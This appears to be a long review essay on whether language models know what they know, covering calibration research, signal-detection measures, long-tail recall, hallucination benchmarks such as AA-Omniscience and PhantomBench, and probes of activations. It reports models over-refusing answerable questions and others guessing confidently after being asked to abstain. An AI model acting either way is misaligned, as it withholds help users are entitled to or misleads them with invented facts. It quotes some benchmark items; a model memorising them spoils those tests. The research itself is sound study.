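Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described the hard-easy effect in 1977. People were overconfident on sets of two-choice questions where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets (recounted in Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000, *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*). Many psychologists took this as evidence of a bias in how people think, such as searching memory only for reasons to believe an answer.

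Others suspected random error. Research on how people revise their opinions had found their probabilities too moderate, while calibration research had found them too extreme. *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) argued that noise in otherwise accurate judgements could produce both results. Suppose that Model E faces the same 1,000 questions and usually states the correct figure, 90% for the easier half and 30% for the harder half, but swaps the two figures a quarter of the time. If a researcher sorts the questions by true difficulty, the model looks too moderate, because its stated confidence averages 75% on the easier half and 45% on the harder half. If the researcher sorts them by stated confidence instead, the model looks too extreme, because answers given at 90% are right 75% of the time and answers given at 30% are right 45% of the time.

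Harvey (1997) objected that people who explain overconfidence this way use the word to mean something other than what psychologists had set out to explain. The objection is strong if the question is whether a motive or habit inflates people's confidence. But the cause makes little difference to a user of Model E, because the model is 15 points overconfident on the harder half and a larger test won't remove that gap.

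Luck does disappear with a larger test. A model that is truly right 75% of the time, and says so, will score 70% on some 100-question tests and 80% on others. It will look five points overconfident on the first kind and five points underconfident on the second. Accuracy enters the comparison twice, once as the measure of difficulty and once inside the overconfidence score, so any error in it creates a hard-easy effect. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out when the effect must appear. If $a$ is accuracy on a test and $f$ is average confidence, then across a series of tests

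$$\text{cov}(a,\, f - a) = \text{cov}(a, f) - \text{var}(a)$$

Overconfidence rises as accuracy falls whenever confidence rises by less than one point for each extra point of accuracy. Someone whose confidence is random will always show this effect. So will a perfectly calibrated person, because luck changes their scores without changing their confidence. Merkle concluded that the effect can't be used to tell good judges from bad ones.

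That conclusion applies more to whether the effect appears than to how large it is. For a perfectly calibrated judge, the effect shrinks as the tests get longer and disappears when the researcher knows the true chance of success. LifeEval calculates that chance from life tables, so luck can't explain why overconfidence rose so steeply with difficulty in the chat models it tested.

Juslin and colleagues tried to measure how much of the human effect would remain. They first compared 95 sets of questions that researchers had chosen by hand or by an unstated method with 35 sets drawn at random from a defined population, such as all large German cities. Average confidence was 73% on both kinds, but accuracy was 64% on the selected sets and 72% on the random ones. Researchers seemed to favour trick questions, where a usually reliable clue points to the wrong answer. Critics had argued that random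 questions produced less overconfidence only because they were easier, so Juslin and colleagues also compared sets with the same accuracy, about 65%. Overconfidence was ten percentage points on the selected sets and five on the random ones.

They then corrected 17 random sets from their own laboratory for two artefacts. One was luck, which they removed by measuring difficulty on half of the questions and overconfidence on the other half. The other was noise near the ends of the scale, where errors can go in only one direction. Before the corrections, overconfidence rose by 0.63 points for each point that accuracy fell. Afterwards it rose by 0.20 points, with a margin of error of 0.27, so there may have been no effect left. They warned that using two corrections together could compound the errors in each.

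Researchers had a similar dispute over the Dunning-Kruger effect. In *Unskilled and unaware of it*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested people on humour, grammar and logic. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average, but put themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack what they would need to notice their mistakes. In support, they found that improving participants' skills helped them recognize their limits.

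Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, offered a simpler explanation. People's estimates are only loosely related to their scores, so low scorers' estimates will lie closer to the average than their scores do (regression to the mean). Most people also think they are better than average, which makes low scorers' errors larger and high scorers' errors smaller. When Krueger and Mueller removed either influence statistically, the difference between the two groups' errors disappeared. Kruger and Dunning answered that regression to the mean did not adequately explain their original data, and later studies that corrected for measurement error supported them.

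Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) ran the most informative test in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*. They built a mathematical model of a person who starts with a belief about their own ability and updates it after each problem. Low scorers overestimated themselves in this model even when everyone was equally good at spotting mistakes, because the starting belief pulled every estimate towards the middle. A second version made low scorers worse at judging whether each answer was right, which changed the shape of the relation between true and estimated scores. Two replications with about 4,000 people each, one on grammar and one on logical reasoning, favoured the second version. In people, then, much of the pattern can arise even if low scorers judge their answers as well as everyone else does, but they do seem to be somewhat worse at it.

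### Why discrimination falls on harder tasks

Discrimination can also fall with accuracy for purely statistical reasons. Take a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, assumes that each review gives the observer some amount of internal evidence, $x$. For negative reviews, $x$ follows a bell curve centred on $-d'/2$, and for positive reviews one centred on $+d'/2$, both with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the curves, $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the strength of the signal in the task. A researcher can estimate it from the observer's answers:

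$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here the hit rate is the share of positive reviews that the observer calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative reviews that the observer calls positive. The function $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve.

An unbiased observer answers "positive" whenever $x$ is above zero. If the two kinds of review are equally common, the probability that this answer is right is

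$$P(\text{right} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d'|x|}}$$

An ideal observer is therefore more confident the further $x$ lies from zero. When $d'$ is 0, the probability of being correct is 50% for every value of $x$, so even perfect self-monitoring cannot separate correct guesses from incorrect ones. The table shows the highest AUROC that an unbiased observer could get from this evidence.

| Signal strength ($d'$) | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal observer |
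|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

If a model's accuracy on a two-choice task falls from 84% to 69% and its AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.66, its self-knowledge is as good as the task allows at both accuracy levels. The user is worse off because the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well, but the cause is a weaker grasp of the task, not a separate failure to monitor that grasp.

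To detect a separate failure, psychologists use meta-$d'$, the value of $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings that the researcher recorded. Dividing it by the actual $d'$ gives the M-ratio, the standard measure of metacognitive efficiency:

$$\text{M-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

A value of 1 means the confidence ratings reflect all the information behind the answers, and 0 means they reflect none of it. The ratio can exceed 1 if the observer gathers more evidence between answering and giving a rating.

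### Three models on three tasks

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied the M-ratio to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 texts in the sentiment task and 10,000 sentences in each of the other two tasks.

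| Model | Task | $d'$ | AUROC | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Sentiment | 3.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | Speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | Missing "the" | 2.84 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek | Sentiment | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek | Speech or writing | 2.52 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Missing "the" | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Mistral | Sentiment | 3.27 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
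| Mistral | Speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | Missing "the" | 1.24 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

DeepSeek's results show why the correction matters. Its M-ratio did not change significantly, even though its AUROC fell from 0.80 on sentiment to 0.57 on missing words, a drop that on its own would suggest a collapse in self-knowledge. GPT-5's M-ratio did not change significantly either, but GPT-5 never came near its limits. Even its lowest $d'$ corresponds to about 88% accuracy for an unbiased observer.

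Of the three models, only Mistral lost some efficiency on harder tasks, and it kept most of it. Its M-ratio was 0.90 on sentiment and significantly lower on both of the harder tasks. Difficulty alone doesn't explain these differences well, because Mistral's $d'$ nearly halved between the speech task and the missing-word task, but the difference in M-ratio was not significant.

The M-ratio can also make a confidence signal look more useful than it is. DeepSeek's meta-$d'$ on the missing-word task was 0.89. An ideal observer with that meta-$d'$ would have an AUROC of about 0.64 on a fine-grained scale, but DeepSeek's was 0.57. At least part of the difference probably arises because the models used the whole five-point scale only for sentiment, and answers with the same rating can't be ranked. The M-ratio is designed not to depend on where a model places its confidence levels, so this bunching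 barely lowers it, but nearly identical ratings give a user little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Servajean and Servajean also note that recent work has challenged the assumption that the M-ratio is fully independent of $d'$.

In a second experiment, the prompt warned the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk. A cautious observer should then demand more evidence before giving that answer. This shifts the criterion, $c$, which is the level of evidence at which the observer switches from one answer to the other. GPT-5's criterion moved in the right direction on every task. On the speech-or-writing task, it was −0.13 with no warning, −1.21 when one answer was risky and 1.00 when the other was. The criteria for DeepSeek and Mistral usually moved in the right direction too, but by less, and each model failed to respond significantly to one of the warnings.

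A model could move its criterion without self-knowledge by switching some of its risky answers to safe ones at random. Random switching would lower $d'$, because the model would give up well-supported answers along with doubtful ones. On sentiment, GPT-5 moved its criterion from −0.63 to 0.93 with no clear change in $d'$, which suggests that it gave up mainly the answers for which it had the least evidence. The case for self-knowledge is weaker on missing words, where GPT-5's $d'$ differed by up to 41% between conditions.

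### Open questions and a faulty marker

Most tasks that people give language models have more than two possible answers. When questions are open, a model could get almost all of them wrong and still know which of its answers are right. A person asked for the phone numbers of a hundred strangers and one friend would get about 1% right and know which number was right. The ceiling on AUROC in the table above therefore doesn't apply to open questions, and neither does meta-$d'$.

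Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, explains why. Meta-$d'$ compares how well an observer tells two kinds of item apart with how well its confidence tracks the result. An open-ended question doesn't present two kinds of item, so some researchers have used right and wrong answers instead. But then both $d'$ and meta-$d'$ come from the same table of confidence against correctness, and their ratio, the M-ratio, stays near 1 whatever the model does. An earlier version of Cacioli's paper did this, and *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, still cites that version's finding that AUROC and the M-ratio rank models in opposite orders.

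The replacement measures how much a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right:

$$\text{meta-}I_{2r} = \frac{I(\text{correctness};\, \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correctness})}$$

The measure is the fraction of the entropy of correctness that confidence removes, where the entropy of correctness is the uncertainty about whether a randomly chosen answer is right. It is 0 if confidence carries no information about this and 1 if confidence fully determines it. Model C would score 0.30 and Model D would score 0. The measure works for any kind of question, but it corrects for less than the M-ratio does, because it adjusts for the share of right answers but not for how much evidence the model had to judge them by. In Cacioli's data, it ranked the models in the same order as AUROC did.

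Cacioli applied it to four small open models, which answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures (settings for the randomness of the output). Confidence was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Earlier versions of the paper reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence, and that on trivia the ranking by accuracy was the exact reverse of the ranking by informativeness. If this had held up, it would have suggested that weaker models are better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones.

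The result came largely from a marking error. The marking program looked for a close match with an accepted answer and often failed to find one inside a longer sentence. A comparison with 1,200 human judgements showed that it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After Cacioli corrected the program, Mistral 7B's accuracy on trivia rose from 42.7% to 56.0%, and its score for informative confidence fell from 0.328, the highest of the four, to 0.206, the third highest. The rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on trivia and was 0.00 on a second question set, Natural Questions. With only four models, chance alone would produce a correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six.

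In *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), Cacioli had already reported that the program missed 30.1% of correct answers overall, but judged that this wouldn't affect the comparisons because the errors were uniform. In fact, the error rate differed between models because some wrote longer answers than others. Of the answers that the corrected program still rejects, 18.4% are right, and this rate differs between models by a factor of 2.4.

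Several other findings held up. Raising the temperature lowered every model's accuracy, but it hardly changed how informative confidence was for three of the four models and made it more informative for the fourth. Differences between models can't explain this, because each model is compared with itself, though raising the temperature adds randomness rather than making the questions harder. Confidence was least informative on science and technology for all four models. More informative confidence also had a practical benefit. Keeping only the most confident half of each model's answers raised accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0% for Llama 3 8B Base, and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma 2 9B, the most accurate model but the one with the least informative confidence.

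### What a fair test needs

A fair test has to measure difficulty on separate answers from those used to assess the model's confidence. When the true chance of success is unknown, a researcher can have the model attempt each question many times, sort the questions by the model's success rate on half of the attempts, and measure confidence and accuracy on the other half. A lucky run of correct answers then can't both make a question look easy and make the model look underconfident.

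The labels have to be accurate on easy questions as well as hard ones. Suppose that 5% of the answers in a key are wrong and a model truly gets 95% of the questions right. About half of its apparent mistakes will then be correct answers, so even if it gave high confidence to every right answer and low confidence to every wrong one, its AUROC would be only about 0.75. If the model truly got half of the questions right, the same key would lower its AUROC only to about 0.98. Label errors can therefore hide a loss of self-knowledge on hard questions by making the model look worse on easy ones. The corrections in HLE-Verified show that even expert-written keys can contain many errors, and Cacioli's experience shows that researchers have to check the marking for each model separately.

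A measure of how well a model knows what it knows has to account for how often it answers correctly. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. The yes-or-no reports matched the actual results 90.7% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash, 84.7% for GPT-5.2 and 81.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But all three models would have matched more often by always saying yes. Gemini, for example, got 92.7% of the questions right. On a measure that corrects for the tendency to say yes, Gemini scored 0.68, GPT-5.2 scored 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95.

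That measure still doesn't adjust for signal strength, whereas the M-ratio does so for two-choice tasks. Servajean and Servajean made that adjustment, but their three tasks differ in type as well as difficulty. Mistral's lower efficiency on two of them could therefore be due to unfamiliar material as easily as to being near the limits of its ability.

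## Do models know which rare facts they lack?

How often a fact appears in training text is one measure of its difficulty, and researchers can determine it before asking a model anything. Much of the text is about a few famous people, places and products, while the rest is spread across a very large number of obscure ones. Researchers call a rarely mentioned fact a long-tail fact.

### Frequency and recall

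In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) searched training collections for documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they would look for documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The group also retrained a smaller model without some of the documents, and its accuracy dropped on the questions those documents covered. The pattern therefore doesn't arise only because people write more about easy subjects.

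For *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions made from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Larger models did much better than smaller ones on popular subjects but hardly better on obscure ones.

Those models are long obsolete, but recall still limits the best current ones. On HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right without tools. On the knowledge questions, Opus got 58% and Astra got 50%.

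Poor recall of obscure facts is compatible with perfect self-knowledge, as long as confidence falls as fast as recall does.

### Does confidence fall as fast?

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had models recommend products to users and checked whether each product was in the catalogue. For some users, the target item, which the recommender should find, was popular. For others, it was obscure. On Amazon data, the share of recommendations in the catalogue fell from 52.1% for the popular group to 28.2% for the obscure group with a Mistral model, and from 50.0% to 40.0% with a Claude model, but average confidence hardly changed.

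Stated confidence was also a poor filter. Withholding low-confidence recommendations reduced the share of invented products by a median of 0.02 percentage points across 48 combinations of model, catalogue and threshold. In 18 of those combinations, the remaining recommendations were worse than the full set. The test is somewhat unfair, since a real product can be missing from a particular catalogue and a model has no way to detect that.

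A model's confidence may depend more on how familiar an answer is than on whether it is true. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that models' wrong answers to factual questions were often more popular than the right ones, or more strongly associated with the subject of the question. Confidence was closely related to how often the subject and the model's answer occur together, even when the answer was wrong. These are correlations, and the popularity figures only approximate what was in the training text.

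The pattern is starker in multiple-choice questions. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), accuracy fell from 45% when models chose an obscure name to 3% when they chose a famous one, but average confidence stayed between 54% and 59%. When the right option was "none of the above", models chose it 11% of the time and chose the most famous name 34% of the time. Guessing would normally give an accuracy well above 3%, so the famous names were probably wrong options in most of these questions. Ordinary questions would mislead a model less often, but a model that noticed it was guessing should still have lowered its confidence.

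Some models do respond to how obscure a subject is. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted entities by how many statements Wikidata holds about them, then measured how much models knew about 200 entities at each of three popularity levels. It measured precision, the share of a model's facts that were right, and recall, the share of the reference facts that the model produced.

| Model | Precision: least popular | Precision: most popular | Recall: least popular | Recall: most popular |
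|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 62% | 34% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 48% | 35% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46% | 43% | 9% | 9% |

GPT-5.4 had about the same recall as DeepSeek V3.2 on both the most and least popular entities, but far higher precision on the least popular. If both measures count the same matches, recall divided by precision is the number of facts a model offered for each fact on the reference list. By this measure, GPT-5.4 offered fewer facts when it knew less (0.76 on the most popular entities and 0.49 on the least popular), while DeepSeek offered almost as many (0.98 and 0.95).

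### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public comparison of how models handle facts they lack. An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Each has a short, exact answer. One question is which county contained the farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas case.

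Models answer without tools or reference material. The prompt tells them that saying they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer, so the benchmark measures restraint when the user has asked for it. A second model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the right figure is 24.8, for example, "25" is partly correct. With $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ as the numbers of answers in those four classes,

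$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad\quad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that a model got right. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer when it could have abstained, so a rate of 80% does not mean that 80% of the model's answers are wrong. Writing $A$ for accuracy and $H$ for hallucination rate, the three measures are related by

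$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \bigl[A - H(1-A)\bigr]$$

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy and those it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. The table shows the leaders on its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page at the start of November 2026, before that month's new models.

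| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 at lower effort, 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

No model appears in both of the last two rows. Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so by the formula its hallucination rate must be about 69%. Out of 100 questions, it gets 68 right and about 22 wrong, and it declines or partly answers the other 10. Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59 right and 5 wrong. Gemini 4 Argon gets only about 2 wrong, but it gets at most about 48 right, because its net score is no higher than 46.

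All figures are for version 1, the original, which allows a comparison of more models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy at its launch, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 92% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, whose accuracy was four points higher than Sol's. The results for the two Google models are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rate.

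| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Declined or partly right | Right, of answers marked right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 6% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 92% | 38% | 3% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | 19% | 18% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 50% | 23% | 22% | 71% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 15% | 8% | 42% | 87% |

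These models answer broadly similar shares of the questions correctly, but they differ greatly in how often they guess when they lack the answer. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered almost everything, even though the prompt asked them not to guess. Weaker models can also guess less often than stronger ones. When Jackson and colleagues first ran the benchmark, Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 got 39% right and had a rate of 81%.

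### Is a low rate just refusal?

A model can get a low hallucination rate without any self-knowledge by declining nearly every question. If it declined them all, its hallucination rate would be 0%, and its net score of 0 would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the first results. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis lists on a later version 1 leaderboard is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that is unlikely to know many of these facts.

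However, Gemini 4 Argon mostly declined questions that it would have got wrong. The last column of the table shows that it was right on 87% of the answers it gave. If it had declined questions at random, it would have got about 87% of the whole set right by answering everything, but no model on that leaderboard got more than 67% right.

Argon probably also refused some questions it would have answered correctly. Compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, it gave about 15 fewer wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones per 100 questions. If the two models know the same facts, three-quarters of Argon's extra refusals prevented a mistake and a quarter lost a correct answer. That loss is avoidable, since GPT-6 Astra gave half as many wrong answers as GPT-5.6 Sol and more right ones. But these comparisons are between different models, and the benchmark doesn't record what a model would have answered if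 it had been unable to refuse.

Whether Argon declines to answer too often depends on how bad a wrong answer is. The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. By this measure, Argon and GPT-6 Astra are almost level, at 42 and 43. If a wrong answer lost three times as many points, Argon would lead by about 21 points.

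AA-Omniscience doesn't record how common each fact is, so it can't show whether a model's restraint weakens at a particular level of rarity. Evidence from inside models suggests where that might happen.

### A default refusal and its off switch

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, answers a question. They split its activations into features, which are patterns that tend to correspond to a recognizable concept. One group of features promotes a "can't answer" response and is active by default when someone asks the assistant a question. A second group becomes active for familiar names and suppresses the first.

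When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers basketball because his name activates "known entity" features, which switch off the refusal. It declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers artificially activated those features, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 models. Some features were active for films, songs, cities and athletes that the model knew, and others for those it didn't. Strengthening the "unknown" features made the chat model decline questions about famous entities, and strengthening the "known" ones made it invent facts about entities it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The researchers had found the features in the base model, before chat training, so that training seems to have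 attached refusal to a signal that was already there.

This arrangement can fail because the signal depends on the name, even when the question is about a particular fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy didn't write. His name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, but the model didn't have the answer, so it produced a plausible one from the same field.

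This predicts that models should do worst on half-known subjects, not on the most obscure ones. A model still refuses when a name is wholly unfamiliar, and it usually answers correctly when the subject is well known. With a half-known subject, it recognizes the name but lacks the fact. Many AA-Omniscience questions seem to be of this kind. One is about which version of NumPy, a widely used software library, first accepted an empty list for one setting of one function. Any current model will recognize NumPy, but few of its users could answer the question.

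The experiments on Gemma 2 don't directly test entities that fall between known and unknown. Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they left out the rest.

### Things that don't exist

The other half of the prediction, that models will decline questions about wholly unknown things, is easier to test. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real names to make more than 60,000 names for things that don't exist, such as the medical term "levamisole dermatitis" and the "Dock Hill miners' strike". They kept only names that never appeared in more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text, then asked models whether each thing exists, what it means, and when and where it originated. Any information a model gives about an invented thing is a hallucination, so the hallucination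 rate is the share of questions on which the model didn't abstain.

The full test covered six small and medium-sized open models. The rate was 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 33.9% for Mistral 7B and 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The Llama and Qwen results fit the idea of a default refusal, but the Gemma 3 result doesn't. On one subset, Gemma 3 12B explained the meaning of 87% of the invented terms, compared with 28% for Gemma 2 9B, which belongs to the generation in which Ferrando and colleagues found the signal. Models evidently differ in whether they have a default refusal, or in how strong it is.

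A model can also recognize that something doesn't exist and still answer a question about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to abstain only 2.8% of the time when Jung and Gonen asked it directly whether invented terms exist, but 35% of the time when they asked what the terms mean, which presumes that they exist.

The invented names are partly familiar because their parts are real, which could explain some of the failures. "Delta Air train crash", for example, contains the name of a real airline. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 29% of invented events, places and works as real, and 2.8% of invented technical terms. But Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern, accepting 7% of the invented entities and 14% of the terms. Human raters also found the invented entities less specific than real ones, so a model might read some of them as ordinary descriptions.

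Larger models did not reliably do better. On the meaning of invented terms, Llama 3 70B had a rate of 51% and the 8B version 26%. Among Qwen 3 models, rates generally fell up to 14 billion parameters and rose again at 32 billion. A larger model has seen more names, so it might recognize more fragments, but Jung and Gonen did not test that explanation.

Jung and Gonen compared how often models declined to answer questions about invented things and about real but rare ones, which appeared at most 15 times in the text collection. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name, the abstention rates for invented and rare things had a correlation of 0.755. The correlation was 0.322 for invented and common things, which appeared at least 500 times. They conclude that invented things can stand in for rare ones in tests of abstention.

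That is reasonable for predicting which models abstain more, but it doesn't show whether half-known facts are worse. The prediction is about how far apart two sets of rates are, and they can be strongly correlated even if one is always much higher than the other. The comparison also leaves out everything that appeared between 16 and 499 times, where much of the gray zone may lie. It records whether a model abstained on a rare subject, not whether its answer was right.

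PhantomBench also supports the worry about excessive refusal. The three models that abstained most on invented things, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common ones. Abstentions can also mislead, since 11 of the 64 that Jung and Gonen checked by hand included false information about something related.

*HalluHard* (2026) tests models in conversations instead of on single questions. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, and requires models to cite sources for their factual claims. An automated judge searches the web to check that each source exists and supports the claim. The strongest configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still hallucinated about 30% of the time. Even with search, models often cited sources that didn't support their claims. These errors resemble the Karpathy mistake because the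 model has a real name to work with but gets the content wrong. Search makes the cause harder to identify, though, because a model can also misread a page it has just retrieved.

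## Does self-knowledge carry over to unfamiliar kinds of question?

A question about a rare fact is a familiar kind of question with an unfamiliar answer. Sometimes the kind of question is unfamiliar too, and the right response depends on why it is unfamiliar.

If the subject or format is new, the model may still succeed. A model with accurate self-knowledge would lower its confidence only as far as its accuracy fell, and would still be more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones. If the question is about an event after training ended, the model can't have learned the answer, so it should search for the answer or explain that the event may be too recent. If the question has no answer, because nobody knows it or a necessary detail is missing, more knowledge wouldn't help, and the model should point out the problem.

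### A probe for correctness

The most detailed evidence on new subjects comes from probes of models' activations. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, gave four small open models questions from ten datasets and marked each answer right or wrong. They then trained a classifier, or probe, to predict the mark from activations recorded at a single layer and token as the model wrote. Earlier probes often read the last token, but the signal is strongest in the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city".

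The table shows AUROCs for two of the models, with each probe tested on the dataset that supplied its training questions.

| Signal | Mistral 7B: trivia | Mistral 7B: maths | Llama 3 8B: trivia | Llama 3 8B: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Lowest token score in the answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
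| Probe at the answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Orgad and colleagues then tried each probe on the other nine datasets. Most scores stayed above 0.5, but the probes rarely beat the token scores, which need no training. The raw transfer scores are also inflated, because a reversed signal is counted as a success, so an AUROC of 0.3 becomes 0.7. Probes did carry over between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two tests of common sense. They concluded that models have many separate signals of correctness, each tied to a skill.

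Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found better transfer with a probe that reads the activations before the model starts to answer. They trained the probe on trivia for six open models and compared it with the models' stated confidence and with a predictor that was also trained on trivia but saw only the text of the question. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Text-only predictor | Stated confidence |
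|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| School word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia, the text-only predictor beat the probe for five of the six models. The wording of a question can reveal how hard it is, so a high score on a probe's own dataset is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The predictor did much worse on most other kinds of question, while the probe held up on everything except word problems and, for some models, questions about medals. The probe must therefore have picked up something about the model itself.

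The trivia probe's failure on word problems more likely comes from the several steps they require than from the split between factual and arithmetic correctness that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe. In their results, the probe worked very well on sums such as 5 plus 2. When the probe reads the model's activations on a word problem, the model hasn't taken any of the steps yet.

### Is the loss the model's or the probe's?

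A probe may fail on new questions because of how it was trained, as P(IK) did on story completion. It may have learned a cue that was correlated with correctness only in its training questions. Early probes for true statements failed on sentences containing "not", according to *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), a probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, had close to chance accuracy (50%) on other datasets. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that training on 40 datasets improved transfer.

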